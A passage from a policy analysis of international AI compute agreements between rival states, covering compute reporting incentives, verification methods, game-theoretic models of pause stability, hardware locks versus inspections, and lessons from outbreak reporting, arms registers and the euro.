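Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. On this view, Washington and Beijing might exchange compute reports partly to keep other states from catching up. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks analysts should ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate before asking how to verify a deal.

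The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, takes a harsher view (NIPP, 2026). It doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals, and it complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. The first objection applies less to reporting, because reporting computing power does not limit it. The second is more troubling, because a state has little reason to report fully if it expects its rival to overlook omissions.

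Some features of compute make the trade-off milder and others make it worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian companies run the sites and few other secrets are kept there. Many commercial data centres fit that description, although the model weights inside them are valuable secrets. They expect more trouble with anything that is small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian equipment, as AI chips are. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases. A compute agreement could similarly cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones, but that would give governments a reason to move sensitive work into the military sites.

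### Outbreak reports and travel bans

Governments have long had to decide whether to report things that others may punish them for. The International Health Regulations, the main global rules on disease outbreaks, once required states to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, governments did not always do so, often because they feared reactions that would hurt travel and trade. China told the WHO about SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, in February 2003, 87 days after the date it later gave for the start of the outbreak. SARS then spread to 29 countries and, by the estimates in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, cost the world economy $30–100 billion. Some of the delay may have been innocent, since doctors need time to recognise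 a new disease.

Member states revised the regulations in 2005 to encourage faster reports. The new rules let the WHO use information from non-government sources, declare an international emergency, advise states which restrictions to avoid, and publicly criticise those that ignored its advice. But the advice was not binding, and the revision dropped an earlier procedure for settling disputes.

The first test was the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. The WHO recommended against trade and travel restrictions because it believed they would not stop the disease, but 47 of its 193 members imposed them. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments did so to protect themselves politically. Democracies with weak health systems were especially likely to impose restrictions, and to act quickly, because their leaders had the most to fear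 from an angry public. Mexico, where the outbreak began, lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring, according to a figure Worsnop cites.

A country that reports an outbreak can face a high risk of retaliation even if only about a quarter of governments impose barriers, because it has many possible retaliators. If each of its three main trading partners had an independent 24 percent chance of imposing a barrier, the chance that at least one would do so would be 56 percent. The same arithmetic is a reason to send compute reports to few governments.

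Over 40 countries restricted travel during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Worsnop (2017) reports in *Provoking Barriers* that only two of them had done so before the WHO declared an emergency, and almost half acted within about two weeks of the declaration. The pattern remained after she accounted for the severity of the outbreak and media attention. This evidence comes from a single epidemic, but it suggests that an official alarm can provoke the travel restrictions that make states reluctant to report outbreaks. The WHO did not use its power to criticise offenders after either outbreak, probably because it depends on its members for money and cooperation.

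Another of Worsnop's studies, *Concealing Disease*, uses data on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and finds that governments reported late both because they lacked the capacity to detect disease and because they were unwilling to report it. During COVID-19, travel restrictions became almost universal despite the WHO's initial advice, as Worsnop recounts in *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre*. A government deciding today whether to report a new disease would have good reason to expect such restrictions again.

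Some evidence also suggests that the 2005 International Health Regulations have improved outbreak reporting. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* links their adoption to a smaller time gap between reports by ProMED-mail, an online alert service, and reports by the WHO. The paper's data on countries' development and health workers came from a single year, so it provides little evidence about causes. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* notes that reporting can also bring countries medical assistance, including vaccines.

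The amendments that member states adopted in June 2024 mostly affect that side of the inequality. They added a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", promised more help with funding and medical supplies, and set up a committee to support compliance without punishing anyone. They took effect in September 2025 for most states, though the United States rejected them. WHO advice against travel bans is still not binding, so the amendments probably did more to raise r than to lower p.

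Nearly every state has a legal duty to report outbreaks, but the duty has not prevented delay, because other states remain free to punish the country that reports. A duty to report computing power would have the same weakness. It could also be easier to evade, because a serious outbreak usually becomes visible within weeks whatever the government says, while a well-hidden cluster of chips might not.

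### A voluntary register of weapons

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is much less demanding. The General Assembly created it in 1991, after the Gulf War showed how many weapons Iraq had bought. Each year the UN invites governments to report their imports and exports in seven categories, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Participation is voluntary, and governments that don't report face no penalty.

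Participation peaked in the early 2000s, when more than 120 governments reported each year, then fell by about half over the next decade or so. Many of the early reports came from governments with nothing to declare, so the decline overstates how much information the register lost.

Fear can't explain most of this decline. If an exporter has already reported a shipment of tanks, the importer reveals little by confirming it, so pL is close to zero. But r is also close to zero for a small country that nobody suspects of an arms build-up, so even a few days of paperwork may be too much. Voluntary compute reporting could decline in the same way among states with few chips, which would matter little as long as the developer states kept reporting.

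China's behaviour is more relevant to AI. It stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had included arms sales to Taiwan in its own reports, and it didn't return until 2007. The dispute was about Taiwan's status, not the accuracy of anyone's figures. A reporting arrangement between Washington and Beijing could also break down over Taiwan, particularly since most advanced AI chips are made there.

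The register also has a gap that a compute agreement would need to close. It covers transfers between countries, while weapons a state already holds or makes at home are only optional background information. Governments found it easier to accept reporting transfers because two parties already know about each one. For AI chips, an equivalent rule would cover exports from Taiwan but not the chips China makes for its own use.

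### Checking a compute report

A recipient can check compute reports in several ways, but they answer different questions. The readiness ratings below follow Ansari, who assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026:

| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | How many chips factories made and who first bought them | Customers, resale routes and smuggling | Trade data ready; a chip registry still needs engineering |
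| Satellite images and power data | Where large sites are and roughly how much electricity they use | Locations, many of which outsiders already know | Ready for rough estimates |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a declared site contains | Layout, security and possibly company secrets | Ready |
| Chip location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | The chip's general location | Software version needs engineering; tamper-resistant version needs research |
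| Sampling of workloads | That chips did the work their owner declared | Code, data and model weights, unless something protects them | Needs research |

#### Supply-chain records

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because new training methods may let many small sites operate as one. Tracking is feasible because fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made advanced logic chips (below 14 nanometres) in 2023. A registry could assign each chip an ID at the factory and track it until its owner destroyed it.

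The registry would have trouble covering chips that companies had already sold, since Epoch AI could not trace the owners of more than a fifth of frontier chips. The registry is also the most threatening method for a state holding smuggled chips, because a serial number can be used to trace a chip to its first buyer and perhaps to the middleman.

#### Satellite images and power data

Satellites can find large buildings, infrared sensors can detect their heat, and electricity records roughly indicate how much computing happens inside. These methods require little cooperation, so they add little to L. But a climate simulation can draw as much power as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm.

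Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A gigawatt data centre draws more than 6,000 times as much, so its electricity bill would not reveal a training run of BLOOM's size.

#### On-site inspection

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and set up cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspection takes a lot of labour and is of little use at undeclared sites. The strictest form, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

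#### Chip location checks

A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

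The method's weak point is the private key that identifies each chip, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place. The method would be most useful against smuggling, so a government whose companies relied on smuggled chips would have a strong reason to refuse it.

#### Sampling of workloads

Developers can save snapshots of a model during training, with a record of the data they used. A verifier then picks segments at random, runs them again and compares the results. If 5 percent of the segments are false, the chance that 60 random checks catch at least one is:

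1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

The verifier needs a computer that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, and no rival states share one. The verifier might be able to classify the work without seeing it, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Software has identified AI training this way with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

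The amount of checking needed depends on the size of run the parties want to rule out. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a prohibited run. A site with 5,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-hours available in 30 days. At the draft treaty's rate for these chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 269,000 chip-hours, so the site would have to account for more than 92 percent of its chips' time to rule one out. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the whole site more than seven months, so inspectors could allow much larger gaps in the records.

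Some useful checks need no hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and these can test many kinds of claim. These methods would probably work less well in a country where employees might go to prison for speaking to foreign inspectors.

The methods that were ready in 2026 could verify the number of chips at large, declared sites, but not what those chips were doing. This favours an agreement that begins with chip stocks and data centres. States would have to take each other's reports of individual training runs largely on trust, at least until someone solved the problem of re-running secret work to check them.

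### Making a report safer to give

The remaining option is to lower p, the probability that the rival misuses the report, or to reduce the loss if it does. The most direct way is for the parties to promise not to use reports for export controls or military planning. Tax authorities have similar rules for the bank information they exchange. But this promise is hard to enforce, because a government that acted on a report could claim to have learned the same thing from a spy or a satellite.

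An amnesty would be easier to observe. The exporting government could agree not to penalise anyone over chips declared by a certain date. In the earlier example, this would remove the 6 units of loss that came from smuggled chips, so L would fall to 4 and the state would be willing to report as long as p was below 0.75. One objection is that an amnesty rewards smuggling and may encourage more of it. The exporting government would also have to change its chip controls, so the agreement would no longer cover only reporting.

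Governments could also send their reports to a neutral body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Computing providers would check the notification before granting access. An international body could keep the details private and tell the other parties only whether a declaration was complete.

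Suppose a rival that obtained a report would misuse it with probability 0.8, but the neutral body has only a one in four chance of leaking it. Then p falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and a state with r = 3 and L = 10 becomes willing to report. This result depends on the leak rate, and Iraq's experience with UN inspectors is a warning that the rate may not be low. Coe and Vaynman add that a state may doubt whether the neutral body would reveal any cheating it found.

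Technology might reduce the need for rival states to trust each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses neutral data centres that rivals would build and guard together, and meters that report energy use and network traffic without revealing the computation. It also considers chips that could prove facts about a training run while keeping everything else secret. Optimistic experts expect such chips to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimistic ones think they are impossible.

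A less risky approach is to report aggregate figures, such as a national total of AI chips to the nearest 100,000. A total gives an attacker no addresses or details about individual companies, but it is also less reassuring. If aggregation cut L from 10 to 5 and left r at 3, the state could tolerate any p below 0.6. If it also halved r, the limit would return to 0.3. Aggregation therefore helps only when it reduces the danger by a larger proportion than the reassurance.

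A declared total of computing power is hard to check without the details behind it. A state could give the recipient of its declaration a full list of its sites in sealed, encrypted form, and open only the entries that inspectors choose at random. Opening 60 entries out of 1,000 would expose 6 percent of the sites and, if 5 percent of the entries were false, would reveal at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But this tests only the sites on the list, and a state with smuggled chips would leave some sites off. To detect omissions, the recipient has to start with data centres it discovers by satellite or from an informant, and ask the state to show that they were on the sealed list all along.

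## How long can a limit hold while other inputs keep growing?

A report of a state's chips describes a single date. If the state's compute doubles every six months, then six months later it will have twice as much as it reported, and a year later four times as much. This growth also matters for an agreement that limits research but not compute, because a state that breaks the agreement later will have more chips to use for the restricted research.

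Gan models how long such an agreement could last. In the model, two states stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research, while their stocks of compute keep growing. The model is partly a test of Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed, according to Semafor, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

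### How the follower catches up

In Gan's model, one state leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower does its own research and also picks up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, its progress each month is:

a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after this many months:

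ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

This takes longer than six months, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan assumes 12 months, which implies that about 80 percent of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion. A fuller version, in which research speeds up as models improve, gives 81 percent.

The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are based on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI companies. Both figures are the group's judgements, and nobody has measured either.

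### The response window

If both states pause, the gap between them stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and can close the gap faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would take 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waited two years before breaking the agreement, catching up would take only 5.74 months.

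The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The main example sets the restart time to zero. Comparing the two states' best models would not reveal that the window was shrinking. A fixed inspection standard would also become inadequate. Detection within ten months is fast enough at the start, but a year later the follower can catch up in 8.61 months.

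### How much monitoring is enough?

Whether the agreement survives depends on what each state gains from keeping it. Gan's example gives both states the same payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from assumptions about risks and rewards, such as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both states pause and a 40 percent chance if both race. If a state discovers the other's secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give that state only 0.6.

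The argument then has four steps:

1. A cheat that goes undetected gains 0.7 compared with pausing, and one that is caught loses 1.5. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of discovery within the window is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.
2. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of discoveries per month while a state is cheating. A 32 percent chance of discovery within w months requires m to be at least 0.383/w.
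3. Monitoring costs each state 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race, so m can be at most 0.0556.
4. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The window falls below this critical length at month 18.9:

| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
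| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, the states could still deter cheating, but it would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

Passing this test makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since each state will still race if it expects the other to. Even with the minimum level of monitoring needed to pass, a state that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time, a government would need m to be about 0.19 at the start, more than three times the level either state would accept.

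### Which changes buy time?

Gan's agreement is partial because it covers capability research but leaves out the growth of compute and, in the basic version, how much safety research each state does. The last date at which cooperation is possible changes a great deal with the terms and the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
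| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

After month 31.8, the 36-month pause in the example would end before a cheat could catch up, so the analysis no longer applies.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. The commitment makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, though it doesn't slow a secret programme. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6, so each state will pay more for monitoring and is less tempted to cheat. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The extra inspections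 would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer if that cost rises by less than 27 percent.

A limit on compute growth would also seem to help, but this is an inference from the model's equations, because Gan treats that growth as something the agreement doesn't control. Suppose both states froze their compute when the pause began, and a secret programme couldn't get any more either. With the other numbers unchanged, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it started, so the window would never shrink to 6.89 months. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the window would shrink to that length at around month 42, after the pause had ended.

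In the model, covering compute growth helps the agreement more than covering safety research does, because compute growth is what shrinks the window. But it would cost companies much more in lost revenue, which Gan doesn't count, and a freeze on declared chips wouldn't stop a state from adding smuggled ones to a hidden cluster.

Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would instead let compute keep growing, but any chips added since the deal began would be destroyed if it broke down. Each state might control kill switches in the other's data centres, or both might build in third countries, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would limit what a cheating state could do after it was caught, but someone would still have to detect the cheating in time. The other state might also hesitate to end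 the deal if it would lose its own new data centres.

### When one state slows down alone

Domestic safety rules can increase total risk if the other state keeps racing. Gan simulates two rules for the leading state. A risk ceiling slows development whenever the monthly risk gets too high, and a model lag makes researchers use an older model.

| Rule | Chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe, ignoring the follower | Chance that either state's AI does, with the follower racing |
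|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| Model lag | 68% | 87% |

Both rules make the leader's own development safer. But they slow it most near the end, when AI is most capable, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems while having done less safety research.

Some domestic rules do reduce the global risk, and their effect depends on when a state slows down as well as how much. If the leader puts 5 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety throughout, the risk falls to 41 percent. A year-long pause with continued safety research lowers it further, to 29 percent, but the leader can't pause for longer without being overtaken.

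### How reliable are the dates?

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks as compute grows is more robust because it holds for any payoffs.

The follower in the main example is probably too weak to represent China. At the same level of capability, its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, equivalent to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report a count that attributes at least 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China, or 5.5 percent of the world's total. When Gan raises the follower's own research to 27 percent of the leader's speed, equivalent to about 7 percent of its compute, cooperation ends at month 8. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch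 up in 4.4 months, and cooperation is never possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

The results also depend on how dangerous a race is. The example's payoffs assume less danger than Gan's simulations, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart deters no one. Cooperation becomes possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable. If the danger is much lower, a pause is worth less, and cooperation ends almost immediately.

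Another assumption is that a state loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. A secret advance is therefore decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead. The simulations are also usually set up so that the danger ends when the first state reaches that level. If the other state's programme continues, the risk after a two-year mutual pause rises from 7 to 79 percent.

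Finally, the model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring can reveal. This is a serious omission because the remedy for a shrinking window is more monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals reject monitoring that exposes too much. If security concerns kept m below 0.04, even though the states could afford 0.0556, the critical window would be 9.6 months and cooperation would end soon after month 8.

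### Thresholds that have to fall

The states Gan describes stop all capability research, whereas a cap on training runs lets it continue. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP when governments sign the treaty. The requirement would fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in less than 14 months at the faster rate. Governments would therefore have to lower the cap repeatedly. *The Closing Window* concludes that they would probably also have to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

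A cap on compute would probably do little by itself to slow algorithmic research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and estimates how many researchers could still have developed under various compute limits. It finds that such limits are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Future innovations may need more compute than past ones, but governments would be unwise to rely on this.

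A falling threshold also makes the agreement harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling monitored data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two to remain feasible, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site and only a few factories make advanced chips. Finding hidden sites becomes infeasible first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings.

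Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, or 10^26 in 16 weeks. Enforcing even fairly high compute thresholds therefore depends partly on sales records and informants. But if governments track every new chip, they only have to find hidden sites once, at the start of the agreement, which is a good reason to begin tracking early.

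*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with algorithmic progress by setting low limits from the start. Officials would also test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see how much algorithms had improved. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be at most about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so this limit would leave room for substantial changes.

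### Review dates and exits

An agreement with fixed terms can't keep up with inputs that grow this quickly. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require detection to get faster over time or schedule an earlier restart. In the main example, monitoring must become roughly twice as intense in two years, so negotiators could write that increase into the agreement or review it every six months.

Finke asks when a cap on training compute should be relaxed or ended. Finke's survey covers eight earlier arrangements, including arms control and environmental treaties. None of them states when its purpose would be achieved, and they mostly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave.

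Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During this time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The reason for waiting is that nobody has a good condition for relaxing the cap yet. For instance, governments could relax it after a period without serious AI incidents. This would be easy to check, but it wouldn't show that more powerful systems were safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A panel of experts might judge safety more accurately, but governments may not want to be bound by its judgment.

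A fixed end date is also dangerous because companies can prepare for it. In Gan's model, five years of compute growth would make research at the same level of capability 32 times as fast as at the start. If negotiations failed at that point, the resulting race could be much faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is mainly for a case where an outsider that was far behind has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so members would be free of the cap by about the time the outsider was ready to train. With a longer notice period, they could still be bound by the cap while the outsider overtook them.

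Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years. A longer period would give the remaining members more time to prepare for a departure, and would make sense if they had reliable advance warning of an outsider's new chips. Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

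Notice periods don't protect against a state that cheats instead of leaving. In Gan's example, if a secret programme began at month 24 and the leader took four months to discover it, the leader would have less than two months left to respond.

### Locks on chips, or inspectors?

Governments could build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip was doing, which would support an agreement based on inspections. Alternatively, it could block prohibited work under rules that no state could change on its own.

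Locks seem safer because nobody can simply walk away from them. But Aarne and Petrie judge an agreement by how much the first state to break it would gain. Let V be the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Let D be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the first defector wins. Losing is worth nothing. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if:

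V × (1 − D) × W < 1

If V = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as W is below 0.74. If V is 2, W has to be below 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win.

Under an inspection-based agreement, W may stay close to one half, because a state that discovers a violation can immediately put its own chips to the same use. Under an agreement based on locks, the defector may have spent years secretly finding a way around them. The rival's chips would still be locked when the rival discovered this, which would give the defector a longer lead. In Gan's model, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9 if the leader needed two months to unlock its chips.

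Aarne and Petrie therefore think that inspections would probably be more stable, as long as they detect violations quickly. Locks would be better if a state could do decisive damage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond, but they don't find this very plausible at present. They also acknowledge that an inspection-based agreement could collapse suddenly, since both states would have large stocks of unrestricted chips that they could use in a race.

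Their model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it treats losing to a rival as equally bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, W would have to be below 0.61 when V = 1.5 and D = 0.1. This strengthens the case for whichever design gives the defector the smaller lead.

Locks on chips make the rules easier to adjust. Each version of the rules could expire after, say, three months, and the chips would stop working unless the parties signed a new one. Governments could lower a compute threshold this way as algorithms improved. But a state that had found a way around its own locks could refuse to sign and let its rival's chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the parties extend the old rules without the others. This is difficult with only two states. If both have to sign an extension, either can still block it. If one signature is enough, a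 state could agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones.

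## Should a narrow deal come first, or be part of a wider bargain?

If the limits in an AI agreement have to tighten every few months, the parties need to keep reaching new agreements. They could start with a small duty, such as reporting on large training runs, and add more as they get used to working together. Or they could negotiate AI alongside trade, chips or security, so that each side gets something it wants and has more to lose by cheating.

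### How one agreement could lead to the next

The belief that small agreements grow owes a lot to European integration. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *Monnet's Error?*, associate it with the political scientist Ernst Haas and with Jean Monnet, a French official who helped to found what became the European Union (EU). In 1951 six countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under common institutions. Functionalists, as supporters of this approach became known, expected that handing one function to a shared institution would create pressure to hand over the next. The pressure could arise in two ways:

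- Voters and politicians see the benefits of the first step and want more.
- The first step works badly by itself, and governments have to take further steps to repair it.

Monnet relied partly on a narrow deal creating pressure for wider ones. His collaborator George Ball recalled that coal and steel were awkward to separate from the rest of the economy, and that Monnet expected this to drive governments to pool other production too. But this works only if the narrow deal is hard to reverse, because otherwise governments can solve the problem by cancelling it.

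Guiso and colleagues see a contradiction in the strategy. If voters already want further integration, governments can simply propose it. If voters oppose it and can see where the first step leads, they will reject that step too. The strategy therefore depends partly on voters not knowing what is coming. Rival governments are harder to surprise. Officials in Beijing who receive a proposal for compute reporting will wonder whether limits come next, and those who oppose limits will have a reason to refuse reporting.

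Mengesha applies a version of the argument to AI, based on benefits and trust. He thinks that lasting arrangements often begin locally and expand through overlapping coalitions, and that even a partial arrangement is immediately useful if participants learn from it how others would respond in a crisis. He proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Countries could start with their own registries and connect them later if their procedures were compatible.

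Mengesha supports this with experiments on games in which players must together invest enough to avoid a disaster. When the players were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate. Sharing plans would make each participant more confident that others will act, although it would not reveal where the danger lies. Mengesha also accepts that organisations might file detailed plans they do not intend to carry out.

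His argument is stronger for companies and friendly governments than for rivals. He considers a binding global agreement unrealistic while states distrust each other as much as they do now, and he suggests cooperation between the United States and Britain as one starting point. Those two countries already trust each other, so their success would be weak evidence that narrow cooperation can create trust between the United States and China.

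### The euro as a test

The euro is probably the largest experiment with this strategy. In 1999, eleven countries adopted a common currency and a common central bank, but they kept their own budgets and supervised their own banks. A country with its own currency can respond to a recession by cutting interest rates or letting the currency fall. Members of the euro gave up both options and got little help from a shared budget in return.

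In 1971, the economist Nicholas Kaldor called it "a dangerous error" to think that European monetary union could come before political union (reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, 2015). He feared that a common currency would create pressures that could break the whole system, which would prevent political union rather than promote it. In *The Political Economy of the European Economic and Monetary Union*, Martin Feldstein also expected disagreements over economic and foreign policy to cause conflict between the members.

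The founders knew about the problem. Romano Prodi, one of them, said it was politically impossible to propose new economic instruments at the time, but that a crisis would someday lead governments to create them. According to Spolaore (2015), many people justified Europe's incomplete institutions this way. He thinks they underestimated how costly it is to integrate such different countries.

The euro crisis came in 2010, when investors began to doubt that several governments could repay their debts. Copelovitch, Frieden and Walter report that economic activity in the euro area was still below its pre-crisis level in 2016, and that the euro crisis and the global financial crisis together did more lasting economic damage in Europe than the Great Depression.

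But Prodi was partly right. In November 2014 the euro area began supervising its banks jointly, which Guiso and colleagues say nobody would have anticipated before the crisis. In *Failing Forward?* (2016), Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier argue that governments with different preferences compromise on incomplete institutions, which then contribute to a crisis. The crisis leads to reforms, but these are incomplete too. The three call this pattern "failing forward". In a 2021 paper, also titled *Failing forward?*, they considered the refugee crisis, Brexit and disputes over the rule of law as well, and concluded that such crises had damaged the EU but also prompted reforms.

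The currency survived and integration went further, so Kaldor's worst case did not happen. But he was right that a partial union could put the whole project at risk, and the repairs came only after years of high unemployment in the worst-hit countries.

### Did Europeans want more integration?

Governments may have pushed through these reforms because the public wanted them, or because they saw no alternative. Guiso and colleagues tried to find out which by studying the 15 countries that had joined the EU by 1995. They used the Eurobarometer, a survey the EU conducts in each member country twice a year. The main question, asked since 1973, was whether membership was good for the respondent's country.

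The survey reaches different people each time, so the researchers could not follow individuals. They grouped respondents by age, gender, nationality, education and job, and compared each group's average answers before and after three turning points: the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 (which set out the path to the common currency), the EU's enlargement in 2004, and the euro crisis.

| | Southern Europe | Central Europe | Northern Europe |
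|---|---|---|---|
| Membership is good, late 1991 | Over 80% | 61% | 59% |
| Membership is good, 2012 | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| For a European government, March 1992 | 85% | 76% | 50% |
| For a European government, March 1993 | 81% | 65% | 40% |

Until 1991 the results fit Monnet's theory well. Support for membership rose, mostly in northern countries and Greece, where people had been sceptical at first. After Maastricht, support fell sharply. The groups whose support for a single market, a single currency or a European government fell most also tended to become less favourable to membership.

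Support for the European project in central Europe was almost back to its 1991 level in 2012, so Guiso and colleagues go too far when they conclude that support dropped every time the project moved forward and never recovered. But support fell sharply in the south, where trust in the EU dropped from 70 to 20 percent in six years, and trust in the European Central Bank dropped from 64 percent in 2008 to 24 percent in 2013.

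Support for the euro itself stayed at around 60 percent in southern Europe but fell from 61 to 43 percent in EU countries that had never adopted it. One explanation is that people inside the euro area feared the consequences of leaving, while people outside had no such reason to support it. A 2014 Pew Research Center survey of seven countries is consistent with this explanation. Most people in each country opposed giving the EU more power, but a strong majority in every country except Italy wanted to keep the euro.

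The survey evidence cannot show that integration caused the loss of support. A currency crisis and the opening of the single market came within a year of the Maastricht Treaty, and unemployment and government borrowing costs seem to explain the drop in 2011 and 2012. But the surveys are fairly strong evidence against the idea that each step of integration makes people want the next. From 1992 onwards, governments mostly moved ahead because retreating would have been very expensive.

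### What kept the euro together

Four conditions helped the euro to survive, and an AI agreement between rivals would have little of any of them.

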